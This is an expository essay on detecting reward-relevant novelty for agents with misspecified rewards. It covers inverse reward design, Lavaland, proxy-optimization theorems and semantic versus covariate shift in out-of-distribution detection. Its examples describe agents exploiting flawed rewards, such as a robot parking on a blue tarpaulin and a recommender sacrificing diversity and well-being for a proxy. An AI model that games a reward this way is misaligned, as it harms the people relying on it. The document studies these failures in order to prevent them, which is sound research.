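# Choosing the representation in which to detect novelty that matters for reward

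## What a novelty detector measures and what a reward leaves out

Novelty detection means recognizing inputs that differ from a system's training data. Most of the machine-learning literature calls it out-of-distribution detection and studies it in image classifiers, where a network trained on ten kinds of object should not label an eleventh as one of them. The same problem arises for an agent that acts on a reward function. People write or train the function with certain situations in mind, but the agent also maximizes it in others, and in some of those the function no longer matches what its designer wants. Detecting those situations would let the agent stop or ask for help.

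Almost every situation is new in some respect. A detector measures novelty in a numerical representation of the situation, such as pixel values or the internal features of a neural network, and the choice of representation determines which changes it can detect.

### Designed and intended reward

In reinforcement learning, a state is the condition of the world at one moment, and an observation is the agent's sensor data about that state, such as a camera image. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns numbers to states or to whole courses of action, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward. Many reward functions are weighted sums of features. For example, in *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) write the reward of one run as $w^\top f$, where $f$ is a vector of the run's features and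 $w$ is a vector of their weights.

Their paper on inferring what a designer meant from the reward she wrote relies on a distinction between two functions. The designed reward is the one she wrote or trained, and the agent optimizes it. The intended reward, which nobody has written down, would express what she wants, including in situations she did not consider.

Take an invented yard robot whose job is to park on a charging platform. At the end of each trip it receives the designed reward

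$$\hat r = 10b - d$$

where $d$ is its distance from the platform in metres and $b$ is the share of blue in the frame of a downward-facing camera. The platform is blue and fills half the frame when the robot stands on it, so parking there earns 5. What the designer wants is closer to

$$r = 5p - d - 20c$$

where $p$ is 1 if the robot stands on the platform and $c$ is 1 if it drove through wet cement on the way; otherwise each is 0. The training yard contained no cement and nothing blue except the platform. On every training trip, therefore, $10b$ equalled $5p$, $c$ was 0, and the two functions gave the same number. No amount of testing in that yard could have told them apart.

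We can classify the features of any such task by whether the designed reward takes them as inputs and whether the intended reward depends on them.

| | Intended reward depends on it | Intended reward does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed reward reads it | Mentioned feature (distance to the platform) | Spurious correlate (blue colour) |
| Designed reward does not read it | Unmentioned feature (wet cement) | Nuisance feature (light in the yard) |

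Now the robot leaves the training yard and meets a change in each cell.

When dusk falls, the camera corrects for brightness, so $b$ stays the same and neither reward function changes value. The light is a nuisance feature only because of that correction. Without it, dusk would change $b$, and the designed reward would depend on the light. A feature's place in the table depends on the two reward functions, and changing the camera driver can change that place.

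The platform is 40 metres away, but in training it was never more than 15 metres away. If the robot stays put, both functions give −40. The written formula still applies at the new distance, although the designer may never have considered whether she wants the robot to travel 40 metres on a low battery. A neural network trained to predict reward from images is less dependable here, because its training did not determine its output at that distance.

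A blue tarpaulin lies 2 metres from the platform and is large enough to fill the frame. The designed reward is 10 − 2 = 8 for parking on the tarpaulin and 5 for parking on the platform, so the robot parks on the tarpaulin, where the intended reward is −2.

Wet cement covers part of the straight path. The straight path and the detour around the cement both end on the platform and earn a designed reward of 5, so a planner that breaks ties by choosing the shorter path drives through the cement. The intended reward is −15 for the straight path and 5 for the detour.

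A reward-relevant shift is a change that alters the intended reward or makes the designed reward a worse guide to it. The tarpaulin and the cement clearly qualify, but the dusk does not. The distant platform also qualifies because the intended reward takes values there that it never took in training, even though the designed reward may still track it well. The detection literature divides novelty differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes semantic shift, in which categories absent from training appear, from covariate shift, in which appearances change while the categories stay the same.

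### Representation, score, threshold

Building a detector takes three steps. The first is to choose a representation, a function $\varphi$ that turns an observation into a list of numbers. For an image, these numbers may be the pixel values or, more often, the activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network. For the yard robot, they could be just the pair $(b, d)$.

The second step is a score that rises as an input departs from the training data. Two distance scores recur throughout the field. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one, $z = \varphi(x)/\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert$, and measure how far a new input lies from its $k$-th nearest training point:

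$$s_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Using the $k$-th neighbour keeps one odd training example from making a strange input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Computing the score requires no assumption about the shape of the training data.

The Mahalanobis score does make one. It came into the field with *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread in each direction and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

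$$s_M(x) = \min_c\, (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a departure more weight in directions where the training data vary little. Without this rescaling, in plain Euclidean distance on $(b, d)$, the robot parked on the tarpaulin at $(1, 2)$ is one unit from its nearest training point, $(0, 2)$, while the robot 40 metres out is 25 units from its nearest training point. The harmful case gets a far smaller score only because $d$ is measured in metres and $b$ in fractions of a frame.

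Real features often violate the Gaussian assumption, which makes the score less reliable. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared two image classifiers on photographs from categories that neither had learned. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis score accepted 31.3% of the novel images on one network and 58.2% on the other, although the second was the more accurate classifier. They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied much more than a Gaussian with shared covariance allows. On the second network, inputs with short vectors scored as familiar whatever they showed. This also explains why plain black or single-colour images often pass as ordinary photographs, because they activate the network so weakly that their feature vectors are short. Scaling all vectors to length one before fitting the Gaussians corrected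 much of the problem.

The third step is to set the threshold $\lambda$, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. This usually requires only familiar data. One picks a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, scores $n$ familiar inputs, sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as $\lambda$. With 10,000 inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 9,500th score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold this way, using nearest-neighbour distances as scores.

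This recipe's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to fresh inputs from the training distribution. Dusk is absent from the training data, so the detector may raise an alarm on every frame after sunset and still have a false-alarm rate of 5% by the usual count. The recipe also does not fix the detection rate, which depends on novel inputs that the designer does not have.

### How researchers grade detectors

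The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the detector's threshold varies. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one. A perfect detector reaches 1 and a random one 0.5. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives these values and cautions that the AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. Suppose one scene in a thousand is novel and a detector catches 95% of novel scenes at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A thousand scenes would produce about fifty false alarms and at most one true one, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be genuine.

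FPR@95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, measures the detector's performance at one threshold. Lower is better, but papers differ on which inputs count as positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and Sun and colleagues count familiar inputs as positives, so their figure is the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts novel inputs as positives, so its figure is the share of familiar inputs flagged as novel when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. These are different points on the same curve, so readers can't compare numbers from different papers without knowing which convention each uses.

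An average can also hide which kinds of novelty a detector catches. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of novel images and the Mahalanobis score missed 38%, averaged over five image sets. The Mahalanobis score did much better on photographs of house numbers, missing 9% against 28%, but much worse on photographs of places, missing 84% against 48%.

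Neither measure depends on harm. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. The best possible score for telling novel from familiar inputs is the likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, the density of novel inputs at $x$ divided by the density of familiar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, no other score achieves a higher detection rate at any false-alarm rate. The ratio contains no term for the task or for the harm a mistake would cause. On a test set of dusk scenes, a detector that flags every scene gets a perfect score, even if none of the scenes would lead to a mistake.

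Paplhám and colleagues also ranked fourteen methods by how well they detect novelty and by how well they locate avoidable error, which they define as a predictor's excess loss over the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.18 when the novel images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they did not. On a set of faces with several age guesses each, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47, so the mismatch varies with the task. They measured avoidable error only on familiar images, so the study doesn't show how the methods would rank on novel inputs that matter.

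### The limit that a representation sets

A better score cannot recover a relevant difference that the representation has lost. If two observations $x$ and $x'$ have the same representation, $\varphi(x) = \varphi(x')$, then $s(\varphi(x)) = s(\varphi(x'))$ for every function $s$, so any threshold flags both observations or neither.

The pair $(b, d)$ is the same for a robot on wet cement as for one on dry paving at the same distance from the platform, so no score computed from the pair can detect the cement. Dusk also leaves the pair unchanged, which is what the designer wants. The distant platform and the large tarpaulin both give values outside the training range.

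Scaling vectors to length one is part of the representation, and even this routine step can erase a difference. Applied to $(b, d)$, it maps both $(0, 15)$ and $(0, 40)$ to $(0, 1)$, so the distant platform becomes undetectable. The same scaling helped in the networks studied by Müller and Hein and by Sun and colleagues, because vector length mostly interfered with detection there. Networks can also learn to merge inputs. In feature collapse, some novel inputs have the same features as familiar ones, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that their distances to every class centre must then match those of the familiar inputs.

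Usually a representation blurs a difference without erasing it, and the limit then takes a statistical form. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $Q$ that of novel ones, and let $P_\varphi$ and $Q_\varphi$ be the distributions of their representations. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. A score with a threshold picks out a set $A$ of representations that raise the alarm. The detection rate is $Q_\varphi(A)$ and the false-alarm rate is $P_\varphi(A)$, and since $A$ is one event among all those over which TV takes the largest gap,

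$$Q_\varphi(A) - P_\varphi(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_\varphi, Q_\varphi)$$

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) takes the same bound from the literature on hypothesis testing and applies it to attacks on private data. The bound also caps the whole curve, and with it the AUROC. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the ceiling as

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$$

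Suppose the robot's representation keeps only the average brightness of the ground, and the total variation distance between the brightness distributions for dry paving and wet cement is 0.3. No detector using that representation can identify more than 35% of the wet cement at a false-alarm rate of 5%, or have an AUROC above 0.755.

An encoder cannot raise this ceiling. For every set $B$ of representations there is a set of inputs, those that $\varphi$ sends into $B$, with the same probability under $P$ and the same under $Q$. Any gap that exists between $P_\varphi$ and $Q_\varphi$ therefore already existed between $P$ and $Q$, and

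$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\varphi, Q_\varphi) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The inequality gives raw observations the highest ceiling, but that alone doesn't make them the best choice, because the ceiling describes what a detector could do if it knew both distributions. A real detector has a finite sample of familiar inputs and no sample of the novelty to come, so its score may fall far short of the ceiling in a space with a million pixels. The ceiling is also as high for dusk as for any other difference the camera can record. A useful representation would bring the distance close to zero when $Q$ consists of dusk scenes and keep it large when $Q$ consists of scenes with wet cement. The inputs of the designed reward do the first but fail completely at the second.

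## Why unmentioned features are where a designed reward goes wrong

The designed reward gives wet cement and dry paving the same value, so a planner that optimizes it cannot tell that the difference matters, and neither can a detector that uses only its inputs. A robot that takes the formula literally treats the missing cement term as a decision not to penalize cement, though the designer never thought about cement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built inverse reward design on this point. Their agent treats the designed reward as evidence about the intended reward and takes into account where the designer tested the reward she wrote.

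### The designer model and the posterior

In the running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains only the target, dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

The inference starts from an assumption about Alice: she tends to write rewards that make the robot behave well, by her own lights, on the training map. Let $w$ be the intended weights, $\hat w$ the weights she wrote, $M$ the training map, and $\bar f(\hat w)$ the average features of the runs that the robot makes on $M$ when it optimizes $\hat w$. Then

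$$P(\hat w \mid w, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \bar f(\hat w)\big)$$

The product $w^\top \bar f(\hat w)$ is the intended reward the robot would earn on $M$ by following Alice's formula. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. When $\beta$ is zero she picks weights at random, and when it is large she almost always picks weights that lead to the best behaviour. In this model, $\hat w$ need not resemble $w$. If two formulas produce the same runs on $M$, Alice is equally likely to write either one, even if the robot would behave very differently under them elsewhere.

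Bayes' rule turns this around. Given a prior $P(w)$ over intended weights, the posterior is

$$P(w \mid \hat w, M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \bar f(\hat w)\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \bar f(w')\big)\,dw'$$

The integral runs over every formula $w'$ that Alice could have written. Dividing by it stops a candidate $w$ from gaining probability merely because it gives high reward to all behaviour. Computing the integral is slow because each $w'$ requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over sampled weights. The other is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour. The robot plans on $M$ with $\hat w$, records the average features, and proceeds as if Alice had given it $\beta$ demonstrations with those features.

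Now split the weights into $w = (v, \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the weight on lava. No run on $M$ can touch lava, so the lava entry of $\bar f(w')$ is zero for every formula $w'$. The exponent therefore does not contain $\ell$, and neither does $Z$. If the prior treats $\ell$ as independent of the other weights, then

$$P(\ell \mid \hat w, M) = P(\ell)$$

Alice's formula leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before. This would be true even if she were a flawless designer, because $\beta$, which represents the designer's reliability, multiplies a quantity that doesn't depend on lava.

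For this result, inverse reward design needs the designed reward to depend on the training map, because the map separates the weights Alice tested from those she could not have tested. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead treats the designed reward as a random draw that, once the intended reward is fixed, does not depend on the environment.

### From uncertainty to a route

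Suppose the lava weight is −10, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and crossing one lava cell avoids a detour that would add 4 points of travel penalty.

| Planner | Lava weight it uses | Gain from crossing | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0, as in Alice's formula | 0 + 4 = 4 | Crosses |
| Expected-value | −3, the mean | −3 + 4 = 1 | Crosses |
| Worst-case | −10, the lowest | −10 + 4 = −6 | Goes round |

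The expected-value planner has the right uncertainty about the reward weights but does not use it. When the reward is linear in the weights, maximizing its expectation is the same as planning with the average weights, so a wide distribution and a narrow one with the same mean lead to the same route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled weights from the posterior and had the robot maximize its reward under the worst of them.

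*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case. A learner has nearly exact reward estimates for every tile on a grid except one, where its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When it uses the posterior mean, it values the route through that tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it goes through. When it instead subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of the route through the tile drops to 2.7, and the learner goes around.

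Unlike planning with averages, worst-case planning gives different answers depending on what counts as zero. The table takes the detour as zero, so crossing is worth −6, 4 or 5. If crossing is zero instead, the detour is worth 6, −4 or −5, its worst case is −5, and the same planner with the same beliefs drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Setting the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Setting the average features of the training runs to zero worked best, and they suspected this was because the test maps usually still offered a route much like the training ones. For the third, they compared each route with all the others available. They also found that picking the worst weights afresh at every step was much more robust than picking them once for the whole run, which requires a single sample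 to contain the worst value for every terrain.

### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the experimenters drew the designed weights at random. The planner that took the designed reward literally drove through lava when that route was shorter, while the robot that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning avoided it.

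A second version tested a spurious correlate. The robot had two sensors, each with three indicators, and both classified every cell correctly on the training maps. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. If two sensors always give the same reading $x$, a reward of $w_1 x + w_2 x$ depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so the training runs could not determine how to divide the weight between them. The literal planner could go to the lava cells if they were closer. The worst-case planner considered both ways of dividing the weight and headed for the target on which the sensors agreed. The blue tarpaulin in the yard has the same structure, with $10b$ and $5p$ in place of the two readings.

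Both versions gave the robot a ready-made feature for the thing the designer forgot, which real designers seldom have. The third version removed that feature. Each cell now produced 50 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that differed by terrain, and no number stood for lava. The designer had in mind a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the experimenters turned this into a designed reward in two ways. For the raw-observation version, they fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to the reward, using 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains. For the classifier version, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the three rewards to its outputs.

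The robot avoided lava about as reliably with raw observations as with a lava indicator. Every method, including the literal planner, did worse with the classifier.

The literal planner did worse because the classifier has to give lava one of three familiar labels. A map has many lava cells, so there is a fair chance that the classifier labels at least one as target, and the planner then steers towards it. A linear function of the raw numbers also gives lava an arbitrary value, but that value need not equal the target's reward.

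Inverse reward design did worse in the classifier version because the inference was harder. In the raw version, training runs differ mainly in how much dirt, grass and target they cover, so they pin down roughly three combinations of the 50 weights. Lava's typical reading lies partly along directions that those combinations leave free, so candidate rewards that fit Alice's formula equally well disagree sharply about lava, and the worst of them penalizes it. In the classifier version, the inference has to explain the behaviour of a robot that plans over labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it must find a linear reward that reproduces this behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward is, and the first task is much easier when the designed reward is itself linear in the observations. An agent that received only the labels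 would do even worse, since a lava cell labelled "target" would be identical to the target.

The comparison therefore favours keeping the raw observations available to the inference, even if the designer wrote her reward in terms of categories. But the test was narrow, because the terrains were Gaussian clouds and a linear function could represent the intended reward well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that encoding terrain as colour values would probably break the method, because no linear function of red, green and blue would match what Alice wants. No human wrote a reward in these experiments, and the designer model does not account for systematic mistakes.

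### What optimization does to omitted attributes

Lava was absent when Alice designed her reward, but designers also omit things they can plainly see, often because those things are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the omitted things when an agent optimizes everything else.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and the human's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each of them. The attributes compete for resources, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ is also continuous and rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound $b_i$. The agent maximizes a proxy that includes only $J < L$ of the attributes and is continuous and rises with each one it includes.

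Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the optimization would not yet have settled.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two. The numbers that follow assume lower bounds of zero and an invented starting point.

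| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value, so an early trial of this system would have looked like a success.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every $u$, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least $u$ is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Compactness here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction either violates the cost constraint or brings utility below $u$. If this condition holds, then for any such proxy and any $u$, optimization eventually lowers utility to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute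 can fall low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for some proxies.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to show that optimization does harm in a given case, because lower bounds on the features may limit the loss enough that utility still rises. In his example, utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimization ends at about (4.25, 0). Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

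Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The recommendation example meets the condition. Without any diversity, the best feasible total is 17.3, below the starting 18. Like the original results, his concern the long run and do not show how quickly the harm arrives.

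Both versions assume that every attribute uses a resource the agent could use for something else. Optimization puts no pressure on an omitted attribute that doesn't compete with anything in the reward. The yard robot drives through cement because the straight path is shorter. If the cement were off to one side, omitting it from the reward would do no harm.

A designed reward can fail even when it includes every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. A feasible state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives human value down to $\eta$ or lower exactly when some efficient state is worth $\eta$ or less. A restaurant agent rewarded for both the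 number of meals and customer satisfaction may thus serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction altogether. The theorem establishes that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues note, gives no probability of training one.

The two failures differ in how easily they can be detected. An agent that makes a bad trade-off between meals and satisfaction pushes the inputs of its designed reward to unusual values, which a detector on those inputs can flag. Sacrificing an omitted attribute sometimes makes those inputs unusual too, as when revenue more than doubles in the recommendation example, but the yard robot's drive through the cement does not.

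### Evidence about what the designer left out

If a feature is absent from the training map, its weight stays at the prior, and an obvious remedy is to use more maps. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward $\hat w_i$ for each environment $M_i$ and combined them by multiplying the designer models:

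$$P(w \mid \hat w_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\hat w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

When rewards designed for separate environments are combined, a weight keeps its prior only if its feature appears in none of those environments. Ratner and colleagues had people design rewards for grid maps and for a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. Designing a reward separately for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than tuning one reward for all of them at once. Regret, the reward lost relative to the best behaviour, was also 69.8% lower in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. These are the only results here with human designers, although the participants were reproducing a behaviour shown to them rather than expressing their own wishes. The robot planned with the mean of the posterior, so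 the study supports combining rewards but did not test worst-case planning.

Another source of evidence is the state in which people have left the world. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from a room with an unbroken vase in the middle. Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase. She has been walking around this room, however, and someone indifferent to vases would probably have broken it by now. The robot can therefore infer that she cares. Formally, the probability of the observed state $s_0$ under reward weights $\theta$ is a sum over all the pasts that could have led to it,

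$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

and the algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most probable, then adds the result to the reward that Alice specified. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) recasts this as a choice that the human made among possible starting states.

The method of Shah and colleagues can separate unmentioned features from nuisance features, which the designed reward alone cannot do. In the vase room, it inferred a clear penalty for broken vases and only a small positive weight on carpets. The carpet weight came from the few routes that fitted Alice's known starting point, and it shrank to almost nothing when the robot allowed for any starting point. A simpler safeguard, a penalty on every change from the initial state, protected the vase, but in a room with a moving toy train it led the robot to break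 the train immediately so that its position would stop changing. Another, a penalty on making states unreachable, did not lead the robot to break the train. Unlike the method of Shah and colleagues, neither penalty let the robot use up a battery to keep the train running when the task reward did not include that goal.

The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase she never had a chance to break is no evidence of her wishes, so the inferred weight on broken vases was near zero and the robot walked through the vase. Allowing for other starting points solved this case, because from some of them Alice would have passed the vase. Allowing for other starting points doesn't help with lava that has never been near anyone. The method also needs hand-written features, including one for broken vases, and a known model of how the world changes.

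### The cost of caution

An obvious objection is that most of what a designed reward ignores doesn't matter. A yard contains thousands of things besides cement, and a robot that keeps a wide prior on the reward weight of each will find a possible danger in every new scene. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case planner avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as firmly as lava.

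The complaint succeeds when most unread features are harmless and the rest do modest damage, because worst-case planning is then a bad policy. Suppose an unfamiliar terrain has weight −10 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and crossing it saves 4 points. The expected gain from crossing is $4 - 10q$, which is positive whenever $q$ is below 40%. The worst-case planner goes round even at $q = 1\%$, giving up 3.9 points on average each time. But if the bad case loses 1,000 points instead of 10, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%, and going round at 1% is right. The fact that most unmentioned features don't matter is therefore little reason to reject worst-case planning without an estimate of how much damage the few that do can cause, since Neth's condition needs only one omitted attribute that matters enough.

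Asking the designer is often better than either policy. In the earlier example with weights of −10, 0 and +1, a robot that learns the true weight before choosing earns 0, 4 or 5, an average of 3. The expected-value planner averages 1 and the worst-case planner 0, so asking is worth up to 2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such queries to be the main use of the posterior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a related method that corrects a designed reward with human feedback. In one test, on a simulated pandemic, the designed reward penalized critical cases 20 times too lightly, and repairing it took less data than learning a reward from scratch. However, that reward already contained the relevant feature, and only its weight was wrong.

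Another way to limit caution is to shrink the set of rewards from which the worst case comes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans against the worst reward function among those that have a given correlation with the designed one. This excludes far-fetched rewards, and the worst-case rewards can show a designer which features are vulnerable. The method still depends on the features the designer supplies, and the paper lists choosing meaningful ones as an unsolved problem. Inverse reward design also depends on the supplied features. A robot using it will avoid autumn leaves if it has a feature for leaf colour and a wide prior on that feature's weight, but it will drive into lava, however cautious it is, if none of its observations distinguish lava from dirt.

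## Semantic and covariate shift as a guide to which novelty is harmful

A robot that treats every unfamiliar feature with caution avoids autumn leaves as well as lava, so it needs a way to tell which novelties can do harm. Image-classification researchers distinguish new categories (semantic shift) from new appearances (covariate shift), and most want a detector to react to new categories. An agent could use their detectors unchanged if new categories were harmful and new appearances were not.

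### New categories and new appearances

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define the two shifts through the attributes of an image. Its semantic attributes $Y_S$ determine its category, while its covariate attributes $Y_C$ can vary freely without changing the category. For a photograph of a bird, beak shape would belong to $Y_S$ and the background to $Y_C$. Then

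$$\text{semantic shift: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S) \qquad \text{covariate shift: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$$

Either shift can occur without the other. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that learns to recognize dogs and elephants from photographs, paintings and cartoons. A sketch of a dog shows covariate shift alone, and a sketch of a house shows both. A photograph of a house would show semantic shift alone.

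This definition of semantic shift, read literally, also covers a test set with the same animals in different proportions. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses a stricter condition, that the training and test sets share no categories.

The classical definition of covariate shift is different. It requires that the inputs change while the rule from inputs to labels stays the same:

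$$P_{\text{test}}(x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

The classical definition of covariate shift does not refer to appearance, so it can include the arrival of a new category. Let $y$ be what a careful person would call the picture $x$. That person would have called a bicycle a bicycle before any appeared in the data, so adding bicycle photographs changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$. In image detection, by contrast, a new category and covariate shift are treated as opposites.

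An intended reward is also a fixed rule that maps situations to values. The yard robot's designer would always have objected to tracks in wet cement, so the arrival of cement, like dusk, changes the inputs but not the rule. The classical definition counts both as covariate shift, so it can't distinguish them. Only the image-detection usage might distinguish them, so the rest of this section follows it.

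Even in that usage, the boundary between the two shifts depends on what a network has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier whose only categories are dogs and vehicles. A cat looks like semantic shift because it belongs to neither category. But the network may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and then the cat is covariate shift, since it is an animal of unfamiliar appearance.

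### Full-spectrum detection

Benchmarks used to leave out images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed, or count them as novel. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed counting them as familiar, so a detector trained on dogs should accept a blurred image of a dog. One of their benchmarks imitates a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The training images come from one regional image bank in Valencia. Chest X-rays from other sources, such as Hannover Medical School, count as familiar, while CT scans and X-rays of bones count as novel.

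They also tested the energy score, which combines a classifier's raw class scores $f_c(x)$ into $-\log \sum_c \exp f_c(x)$. On a benchmark of handwritten digits it accepted everything as familiar, including pictures of textures and landscapes. Their own score tries to subtract appearance:

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Here $x$ stands for the features in the network's top layer, which mix content and style. The style features $x_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, and $x_s$ is the content that remains. If blur makes $x$ and $x_n$ equally improbable, its effect cancels out. The formula assumes that content and style vary independently, which is false when a category usually appears in a particular style, as polar bears usually appear with snow.

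Zhang and colleagues ran the full-spectrum test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They added corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected set of images to the familiar test images, and left the novel images unchanged. For most methods, the AUROC on the harder novel images fell by more than 0.10. The smallest fall, from 0.729 to 0.662, was for MOS, a method that arranges the categories in a two-level hierarchy. The highest full-spectrum result, 0.697, came from combining a network trained on randomly distorted copies of its images with a score that compares an image's features with those of the training images in each category. A simple classifier built on DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, beat a fully supervised network of the same design in every detection test.

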